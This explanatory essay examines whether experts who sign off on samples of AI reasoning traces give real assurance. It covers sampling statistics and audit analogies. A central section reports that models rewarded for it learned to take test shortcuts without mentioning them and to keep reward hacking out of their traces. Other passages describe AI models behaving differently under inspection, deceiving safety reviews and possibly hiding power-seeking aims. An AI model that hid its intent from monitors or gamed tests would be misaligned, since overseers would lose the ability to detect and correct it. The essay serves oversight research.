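# Can expert sign-off on samples of AI reasoning provide real assurance?

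## What sampled certification claims, and the arithmetic behind it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes while working towards an answer or an action. On a mathematics problem, it may contain a plan, a calculation, a mistake and a second attempt. If the model is an agent, which acts through software tools, the trace may cover which files to change and why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes traces as a standard feature of modern reasoning models, and argues that reading them can expose misbehaviour far better than checking actions and outputs alone.

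Sampled certification is a proposal in which a human expert reviews some of an AI's reasoning traces and signs a statement about all of them. The question is when that signature is evidence about the traces nobody read, rather than a formality.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to think the traces are worth reading. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down, because the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of successive steps internally. The written text serves as working memory for anything longer. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to. But Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete representations of the underlying process, and they warn that when a model doesn't need to think in writing, a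 harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety.

### Why experts can read only a sample

In one experiment in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the reasoning of language models, traces from DeepSeek-R1, now an old reasoning model, averaged 3,903 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is about 2,900 words, at the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading one trace once takes a little over 12 minutes, and reading 100,000 takes about 20,500 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. An expert who stops to check a derivation will need much longer.

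Agents write more. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports how much text, including reasoning, agents generated in sessions of up to an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged between 23,000 and 88,000 tokens depending on the set of tasks, and a person would need more than four and a half hours to read 88,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's automated monitoring of its own coding agents had covered tens of millions of runs. Only software can read that much, so a person who signs off on it has to rely on a sample.

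Suppose an expert reads a random sample of 299 traces out of 100,000, finds nothing wrong and signs. She hasn't read the other 99,701, but she infers that fewer than 1% of all the traces are flawed, because otherwise a sample of this size would very probably have contained a flawed trace, and she would have noticed it. Several hundred traces could still be flawed. She has vouched only for the rate of flaws across the whole set, so a user who takes her signature to mean that an expert checked his particular trace is mistaken.

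### Three claims and five conditions

A certifier who reports "nothing wrong" has to choose among at least three claims: that the answers are right, that the reasoning is sound, or that the model is not misbehaving. If an agent repairs a faulty program and reports success, someone can check whether the repair works by running the program, without reading the trace. Whether the agent had good grounds for the repair depends on its reasoning. The agent may also have reasoned validly about how to disable a test that the program kept failing, which is misbehavior even though the logic is sound.

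A model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about what a character in a story knows or believes. Small models often left that character's perspective out of their reasoning traces even when their final answers were correct. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in leading systems.

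A material flaw is an error or sign of misconduct serious enough to count against certification. Its definition depends on the claim being certified and is set before the review starts. Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar problem when they certify that a country's cattle are free of an infection after testing only some of them. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, list four things to settle in advance: what counts as a case, which population the statement covers, over what period, and how prevalent the infection is assumed to be if it is present. For traces, these correspond to the definition of a material flaw, the set of traces, the dates and model versions, and the tolerable flaw rate, which is the highest share of flawed traces at which the expert may still sign. The right rate depends on the claim, since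 a user may accept one clumsy argument in a hundred but not one attempted sabotage in ten thousand.

Whichever claim the certifier makes, her signature is worth something only under five conditions.

1. The trace shows what matters. If the error or the intention never reaches the text, no reader can find it there.
2. The sample represents the whole.
3. The reviewer notices flaws when they are in front of her.
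4. The reviewer is free to report them, without losing money or work by doing so.
5. The report has consequences, so that a bad result stops a release, forces a repair or at least reaches the people relying on the certificate.

The calculations below cover whether a flawed trace is sampled and whether the reviewer notices the flaw. They don't cover whether the trace accurately records the AI's reasoning, whether the reviewer is free to report a problem, or whether anyone acts on the report. A scheme can fail on any of these points even if its arithmetic is correct.

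### How many clean traces are enough

Let p be the flaw rate, the share of all traces that contain a material flaw. Let s be reviewer sensitivity, the share of flawed traces that the reviewer flags. Draw one trace at random. The chance that it is flawed and that the reviewer flags it is p × s, so the chance that this draw produces no true flag is 1 − ps. Over n independent draws the chance of no true flag at all is (1 − ps)^n. The chance of flagging at least one flaw is what remains:

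1 − (1 − ps)^n

Meletis and colleagues give the same expression for herds, with the sensitivity of a blood test in place of the reviewer's.

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for the sample size gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps). With a perfect reviewer (s = 1) and a tolerable flaw rate of 1%, certification requires a sample of 299 traces in which the reviewer finds no flaws. A tolerable rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the reviewer catches only 40% of flawed traces, the 1% rate requires 748. The table also gives the reading time, at 12.3 minutes per trace.

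| Reviewer sensitivity | Clean traces to rule out a 1% flaw rate | Reading time | Clean traces to rule out a 0.1% flaw rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 61 hours | 2,995 | 614 hours |
| 70% | 427 | 88 hours | 4,279 | 877 hours |
| 40% | 748 | 153 hours | 7,488 | 1,535 hours |

The formula does not include the total number of traces. As long as the sample is a small fraction of that total, 299 traces support the same claim about a hundred thousand traces as about a hundred million, which is much of the attraction of sampling.

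Suppose a certifier reads 299 traces and believes she misses nothing, but her sensitivity is actually 40%. If 1% of all traces are flawed, she has only a 70% chance of flagging at least one. A clean result therefore rules out only flaw rates of about 2.5% or more, although she has certified a limit of 1%. Statisticians and auditors distinguish two sources of error. Sampling risk is the chance that a properly drawn sample misleads because it happens to differ from the whole. Nonsampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as a reviewer missing a flaw in a trace she read. Reading more traces lowers sampling risk, but it doesn't help with a kind of flaw the reviewer never recognises, because her sensitivity to that flaw is zero.

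If a perfect reviewer finds no flaws in n traces, the highest flaw rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the flaw rate, and taking logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. With a perfect reviewer, 300 clean traces give a ceiling of 1%. If the reviewer catches only a fraction s of flawed traces, the ceiling is 3/(ns), so at 40% sensitivity the same 300 traces give 2.5%.

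That ceiling is a poor estimate of the actual flaw rate, but people tend to reuse it as one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cautions that upper 95% bounds, adopted to be conservative, may backfire in later predictions or decisions. Suppose one developer's certifier reads 100 traces, another's reads 1,000, and neither finds a flaw. The ceilings are 3% and 0.3%. A buyer who compares them will see a tenfold difference in quality, when the only known difference is how many traces the experts read.

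The 95% confidence level is how often the procedure would catch a body of traces that was bad at exactly the tolerable rate, not the probability that the traces are good. How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose a reader thinks the flaw rate is either 1% or zero. If he considers the two equally likely, and a perfect reviewer finds no flaws in 299 traces, his probability that the rate is 1% falls to about 5%. If he starts out 90% sure that the rate is 1%, the same result leaves him at 31%.

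A single flaw in a sample does not show that the flaw rate exceeds the tolerance. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to designing disease surveillance, explains that if every test is negative, the investigator may conclude that prevalence is below the chosen threshold, but a single positive does not show that prevalence is above it. Similarly, if the true rate of flawed traces is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% tolerance, a sample of 299 will still contain at least one flawed trace about 26% of the time. A certifier who wants to fail fewer good systems can plan in advance to allow one flaw in a larger sample, which takes 473 traces at the same confidence with a perfect reviewer.

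Sampling gives little assurance about rare flaws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the limits for safety tests that put adversarial prompts to a model and count harmful replies. A clean run of 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. If one rate is double the other and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower. A clean sample can therefore support a claim that answers are mostly right, but a claim that a model never attempts sabotage needs other evidence.

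### Correcting a flag rate for misses and false alarms

Besides missing some flawed traces, the reviewer will flag some sound ones. The share of sound traces she flags is her false-alarm rate. The formula for the chance of at least one true flag leaves out this rate, for a reason Meletis and colleagues give in the case of animal disease. Where infection is rare, investigators follow up every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. Certifiers can do the same with flagged traces, which removes false alarms but not misses, because nobody rechecks an unflagged trace.

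When the aim is to estimate the flaw rate, and following up every flag is too expensive, a correction is available. Call the observed flag rate q and the false-alarm rate f. Flags come from flawed traces that the reviewer catches and from sound traces that she wrongly flags, so

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for the flaw rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2% reads 1,000 traces and flags 39. The raw rate is 3.9%, and the corrected rate is (0.039 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 5%. At 5%, 50 of the traces are flawed, of which she caught 20 and missed 30. She also flagged 19 of the 950 sound traces, so nearly half her flags were false. The raw rate is still too low because she missed more flawed traces than she wrongly flagged sound ones.

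Correction can also lower an estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false-alarm rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A certifier who measures her reviewers' error rates on a few dozen test items will face the same kind of uncertainty.

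The corrected estimate becomes less precise as the reviewer gets weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which examines the correction for AI models that grade other models' output, repeats a long-standing caution in epidemiology against applying it indiscriminately. The estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate. In the 1,000-trace example the gap is 0.38, so the 95% range around the corrected 5% runs from about 2% to 8%, even if both of the reviewer's error rates are known exactly. If the gap is zero, she flags flawed and sound traces equally often, so her flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If she flags fewer traces than her supposed false-alarm rate predicts, the formula returns a negative flaw rate, which may be due to chance or to error rates measured on unsuitable material.

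Researchers already apply this correction to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates it with a judge that has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The correction made the most difference where the raw rates were lowest, around 5 to 8%, and shifted a raw rate of about 20% by less than one percentage point. Certification deals with low rates, where a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can exceed the flaw rate being measured. The correction also depends on steady error rates, a point that *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, makes about laboratory tests. The error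 rates of a person who reviews two hundred traces a week are much less steady than those of a laboratory test.

### Who draws the sample

This arithmetic assumes random sampling. Each trace in the body must have a known chance of selection, and the developer must not influence which traces are selected. Otherwise, p is the flaw rate of the traces the developer put forward rather than of the whole body.

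Suppose a developer has 100,000 traces, of which 90,000 are flawless short answers and 10,000 are long agent sessions, 1,000 of them flawed. The overall flaw rate is 1%. A random sample of 299 traces will contain, on average, about 30 long sessions, three of them flawed. If the developer exports only short answers, the expert will find no flaws, whether they read 299 or 29,900. This can happen without cheating, because the short answers may be the easiest to retrieve.

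The developer's influence is hard to avoid, because the traces sit on its computers. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, does not recommend that companies publish internal traces, because publication would create pressure to sanitise them. That worry is reasonable, but keeping the traces private leaves an outside certifier dependent on access that the company arranges.

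A certifier can take more of her sample from long agent sessions, as veterinary programmes often test high-risk animals more heavily, provided that she draws at random within each group and allows for the unequal chances in her calculation. She must also allow for similarity between traces. Ten traces from the same task may share one misunderstanding, in which case she learns little more from reading all ten than from reading one. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the standard adjustment for cows from the same herd, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the members of a group are. With ten traces per task and ρ at 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and as a rough guide the 299 traces become 838.

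A sample that the developer can predict is nearly as bad as one it chooses. If the certifier always reads the first week of each month, staff can clean up that week or run a more cautious version of the model during it. The model itself may also behave differently under inspection. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) argues that a certificate cannot bound later behaviour if the certified system can tell when inspection has ended. Some cars, similarly, kept their emissions low only during tests. A certifier can reduce these risks by having the developer finalise the list of existing traces before she samples from it, drawing traces from ordinary use at unannounced times, and continuing to sample while her certificate is in force.

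## When training changes the reasoning that reviewers read

A certifier can draw a random sample and still be misled if training has changed what the traces contain. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another language model that reads a transcript. If the transcript includes the reasoning trace, the trace can affect the score, and the model may learn to write traces that score well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each let this happen by accident.

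### Google's mistaken penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

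Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of the run, which was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that point to hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The report also describes a comparable run after engineers had removed the reasoning from view, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

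Suppose that at the start of such a run, 1,000 of 100,000 attempts involve a shortcut, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

| Shortcuts per 100,000 attempts | Start of run | End of run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,260 | up 26% |
| Mentioned in the trace | 888 | 801 | down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | up about fourfold |

A certifier could have used any of three methods and still missed that the model was cheating more. If she had used software to search every trace for hacking-related words, she would have reported a 61% improvement. If she had read every trace and counted the shortcuts that the model acknowledged, she would have reported a 10% improvement. If she had read a sample of 299 traces, it would have contained on average 2.7 acknowledged shortcuts at the start and 2.4 at the end, and she would have noticed no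 change.

The correction for missed flaws does not fix her estimate. Suppose she found early in the run that traces reveal 88.8% of shortcuts and kept using that figure. At the end she would divide 801 by 0.888 and estimate 902 shortcuts, when there were 1,260. Planted errors, which are known flaws put among the reviewed items to test the reviewer, would not reveal the problem either. They measure how well she notices flaws that are in the text, and the missing shortcuts no longer appeared there.

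She would have done better to read the solutions too, because the signs of hacking increased there. But some misbehaviour leaves little sign in the solutions. An agent that deliberately does a mediocre job may produce the same work as one that tried and failed. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases, where the reasoning is the main clue.

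Training can teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for reasoning that mentions a shortcut is 0.8. An acknowledged shortcut then earns 0.2, which is less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns the full point, so the algorithm reinforces it. OpenAI had seen the danger earlier, in programming tasks where an agent had to make a set of tests pass. It found that a monitor that could read the agent's reasoning was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. But training the reasoning to meet a standard, such as containing no thoughts of hacking, did not remove all the misbehaviour and could teach the model to hide its intent, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

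### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI discovered its accident in 2026, after building a system to detect this kind of error and running it over past training. In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models used as graders had access to the reasoning of the model being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect the behaviour of interest.

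Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's account and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes two main lines of evidence. First, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the scores. Second, OpenAI's general monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a smaller part of the case, and found that score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

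Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, two graders with slightly different prompts and no access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% disagreement caused by access to the reasoning.

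Suppose, as in the review's example, that the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Such attempts would make up 0.1% of the affected 1.5%, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, an arithmetical error.) If the whole training run involved ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses it may have, even that small share would be 150 million tokens.

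Suppose that before the training, a model mentions such a goal in one trace out of a thousand. An expert who reads 2,995 traces and misses nothing then has a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. If the model learns to leave the goal out, she will find none however many she reads. Redwood Research estimated a probability of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of this kind or of other concerning things. It added that in the power-seeking example the traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Reading traces might therefore still support a certificate that the model does not take harmful actions, but it would not support one that the model has no harmful aims.

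How convincing this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. Some of the reassurance rests on evidence that the company did not share, and the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. OpenAI revised its account to answer the reviewers' most important questions, but they still call the result "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes that the company reports selectively. An outside certifier would be in much the same position, because traces alone do not show what the grader saw during training.

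Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the incidents. A technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training. A miscommunication about exposure also affected Opus 4. Exposure does not prove damage, and exposing 8% of traces to a grader that ignores the reasoning could do less harm than exposing 1% to a grader that punishes it. But anyone who certified those models' traces before the discovery would have relied on a false assumption about their training.

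### Why the outcomes may differ

Google found a clear change in the reasoning and OpenAI found none, though both had let a grader see it. The most likely reason is that Google penalized shortcuts, and the model's reasoning was often the clearest evidence of one, so mentioning a shortcut directly lowered the model's score. OpenAI's graders seem to have given attempts much the same scores as they would have without seeing the reasoning, so the model had little to gain by changing it.

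The amount of exposure also matters, though probably less simply than the percentages suggest. Redwood Research reasons that a weak influence on a very large number of attempts may add up to the same change as a strong influence on a few. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in the reward, then training on a million attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on a hundred attempts in which it entirely determines the reward. Redwood presents this as an estimate and says that teams at the leading companies probably know much more. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and they did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. However, rare admissions of bad motives may be more sensitive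 to training than a confident tone is.

The two companies also measured different things. Google tracked the behaviour that its penalty concerned, comparing how often the model mentioned it with how often the solutions showed signs of it. OpenAI relied mainly on a broad score. If OpenAI's training had suppressed one narrow kind of admission, that score might well have missed it, so OpenAI's null result is weaker evidence than Google's positive one.

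### How monitorability is measured

A reasoning trace can be monitorable without being faithful. A faithful trace reflects the considerations that produced the answer or action. A monitorable trace gives a reader enough to predict misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, even if it leaves out much of what went on inside the model. Reviewers need faithful traces to certify that a model reasoned soundly, but monitorable traces can be enough to certify that it did not misbehave, provided that someone has measured monitorability for the misbehaviour in question.

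*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the OpenAI paper behind the score in the accidental-grading case, proposes three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the task, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and checks whether a monitor, itself a language model, can tell from the trace that the change influenced the model. A process test uses problems that a model can solve only in certain ways and asks the monitor which way the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must say whether the model's work has some property, for example whether its code exploits a weakness in the tests used to check it.

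The paper scores the monitor with a quantity called g-mean², which is its sensitivity multiplied by the share of sound cases that it correctly leaves alone. With sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

g-mean² = s × (1 − f)

A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1, so it scores zero. A monitor that flags nothing also scores zero, although it would be right 99% of the time at a 1% flaw rate. Flagging by coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that catches 90% of flaws with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81.

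The score is a sensible way to compare models, but a certifier cannot work out her error rates from it. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false alarm rate scores 0.64, and so does one with 64% sensitivity and no false alarms. If 1% of traces are flawed, only about 4% of the first monitor's flags will be correct. All of the second monitor's flags will be correct, but it will miss nearly twice as many flaws.

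Guan and colleagues' main results were encouraging. They found that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer traces were generally more so. Reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use had not materially reduced monitorability. The tests also detected simple models that the researchers had deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. A developer could gain some monitorability by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which matches the large model's performance but uses more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read its reasoning about those too also helped. A certifier could use that last technique if the developer gives her access to the model as well as its traces.

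These evaluations are not settled, partly because intervention tests are noisy. A model may change its answer by chance when the hint had no effect. In April 2026, four months after OpenAI introduced the tests, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a filtering method to make the estimates more robust to such cases. A deeper problem is that researchers can only score behaviour they know how to provoke and label. A good average score is weak evidence about behaviour missing from the set, which is the gap that worried Redwood Research. The scores also measure what an AI monitor detects, and a human expert reading the same traces may notice less.

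More recent evidence is less encouraging than the first results. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, it tracks the properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

### What a model can keep out of its reasoning

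In the accidents above, a model learned to write differently because of its rewards. A model might also leave things out deliberately because it knows that someone reads its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) calls the ability to do this controllability. Deliberate evasion is hard to measure directly because current models seem to have no reason to evade monitoring, and a model that has been given a reason may fail to evade it because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing. The researchers therefore tested something simpler, which was whether models followed instructions about what could or could not appear in their reasoning while solving real problems. One instruction was to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

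Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, followed such instructions in its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, against 61.9% in its final answers. Larger models controlled their reasoning better, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that a model could not easily censor its reasoning even when asked. When OpenAI announced the findings in March 2026, it described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last.

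Earlier work found that more reinforcement learning reduces controllability. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning can also increase it, as can training on text that other models generated. The details of the training may explain the difference, but a certifier can no longer assume that controllability stays low or that somebody has measured it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

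Even a low score offers only limited reassurance. A model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" throughout a genetics problem might still easily leave out one sentence about its motive. Training can also shift a model's reasoning even if the model can't follow instructions about that reasoning.

A model can also leave something out of its written reasoning because it doesn't need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for reading traces on models' need for written working memory, but OpenAI found that this need weakens as models improve. Base models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, can solve more without writing out any reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and how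 much a model can solve without written reasoning. It also notes a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more reasoning steps before it has to write anything.

OpenAI calls controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A certificate should therefore state the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model version. A certifier could also ask the developer to rerun the sampled tasks with written reasoning switched off. If the model does about as well, a clean trace is weaker evidence, because the model could have worked out the important part without writing it down.

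### When certification findings feed back into training

After a bad result, the most convenient step for a developer is to retrain the model until it passes, which makes the certifier a grader in the training process. Her few hundred judgments would have little effect on their own, but the developer can use them to train an automated classifier and apply it to millions of traces. Like the model in Google's run, the model can then improve its score either by no longer doing what she objects to or by no longer writing about it, and her next sample will look better in both cases.

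The pressure can arise even if no one rewards or penalises traces. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models, each with a true flaw rate of 1%, and a perfect reviewer reads 299 traces from each. The reviewer has about a 5% chance of finding no flaws in a given model's sample, so the chance that at least one model passes is about 40%. If some candidates describe their shortcuts less openly than others, those candidates are more likely to pass. Developers also train new models on the output of old ones. If they keep only traces that pass certification, the next model will learn from traces that don't mention shortcuts, including some where the old model took one.

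Hiding the traces from the grader is not enough to prevent this. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments that trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on text puzzles. In one version, the model earned points for correct answers and lost points each time a chosen word appeared in its final output. The penalty applied only to the output, but it could change the reasoning too. Since a model writes its answer after its reasoning, reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this spillover, or inheritance from earlier models, matters more for monitorability than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading of reasoning. So a developer that penalises only the bad answers a certifier has found may still make the next set of traces less revealing.

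Some training on traces may be worthwhile. Frontier Model Forum says that process supervision, which rewards good intermediate steps as well as good final answers, may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor. That could suit a developer whose certificate covers only the soundness of written derivations. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for monitorability itself. Their method rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's output, which is roughly how much the trace helps to predict that output. It uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so it doesn't reward the model for evading a particular reader. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method is new, and a trace that predicts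 the output well could still leave out why the model chose it.

It is safer for a developer to respond to a bad certification result without using it in the training reward. The developer can delay the release, tell users the estimated flaw rate, or repair the task so that the shortcut no longer works. Repairing the task removes the gain from cheating whether or not the model mentions the cheating. If the developer retrains the model, the certifier should remeasure how much its traces reveal before comparing a new sample with the old one. She also needs evidence about what the graders saw during training. OpenAI's scan of its past runs produced such evidence, but only after the affected training had finished.

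### Summaries in place of raw traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it withheld the raw traces from users and showed them model-written summaries instead. A developer reluctant to share raw traces might offer a certifier the same kind of summaries. She could read a 200-word summary in under a minute, compared with 12 minutes for the average trace in the earlier example, but she would be certifying the summary rather than the trace.

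The reviewer can now notice a flaw only if the summary preserves it. If the summariser preserves half of all flaws and she catches 40% of those she could see, her sensitivity to flaws in the raw traces is 20%. Ruling out a 1% flaw rate then takes 1,497 clean summaries, compared with 748 clean raw traces. At a minute each, the summaries still take far less time to read, so using them could be worthwhile if the losses were random, but they probably aren't. A summariser that aims for a short, coherent account will tend to drop abandoned ideas and passing remarks, which may include a model's brief consideration of how to fool a test. She cannot find a kind of flaw that the summariser always leaves out. A summary can also make poor reasoning look orderly or introduce new mistakes.

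Few people have read much raw AI reasoning. Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* interviews Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organisation. A colleague believes Schoen has probably read more of it than anyone else alive. The transcripts he discusses include models reasoning about their graders and deceiving safety reviews. If a certifier has to work from summaries, she can ask for the raw traces behind a random part of her sample and have a second expert read them without seeing the summaries. She could then compare the flaws each reader finds to estimate how much the summaries leave out.

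## How financial auditors sample and what their opinion covers

Company auditors also sign statements about records they mostly have not read. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its standard on sampling is *AS 2315*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a similar standard, AU-C 530, for other audits, such as those of private companies. An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements as a whole. In effect, the auditor says that they contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on them. The opinion can therefore be correct even if one invoice in the ledger is wrong.

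### Testing whether a company follows its own rules

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment above $1,000. A payment without approval is a deviation, and auditors use attribute sampling to judge how often deviations occur. Before drawing a sample, the auditor decides on the population (here, all payments above $1,000 during the year), the tolerable rate of deviations, the rate he expects to find, and the sampling risk he will accept.

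The population an auditor samples from has to include whatever might be wrong. An auditor who suspects that some sales are missing from the ledger won't find them by sampling the ledger, so he starts from shipping documents and looks for the matching entries. A certifier has the same problem if the developer's archive is missing some reasoning traces. She could start from actions that agents took, such as changes to code, and check that each one has a trace.

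AS 2315 suggests a tolerable rate of deviations from a control of 5% or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more if the auditor will rely on it less. These rates can be higher than the 1% in the earlier examples because a missed control doesn't always cause an error. A payment without a signature, for example, may still be for a genuine bill. A certifier could reasonably use the 5% rate for procedural lapses, such as a missing human approval.

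Suppose the tolerable rate is 5%, and the auditor expects no deviations and accepts a 5% risk of trusting a control that fails too often. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that a sample of n payments contains no deviations is 0.95^n, by the same reasoning as for traces. This chance is 5.1% for 58 payments and 4.8% for 59, so he needs to sample 59.

If he finds one deviation in the sample of 59, his best estimate of the rate is 1.7%, well below 5%, but the upper 95% confidence limit rises to 7.8%. A control that failed exactly 5% of the time would produce one deviation or none in about 20% of such samples, four times the risk he accepted. He can therefore no longer conclude that the rate is tolerable, though he hasn't shown that it's too high.

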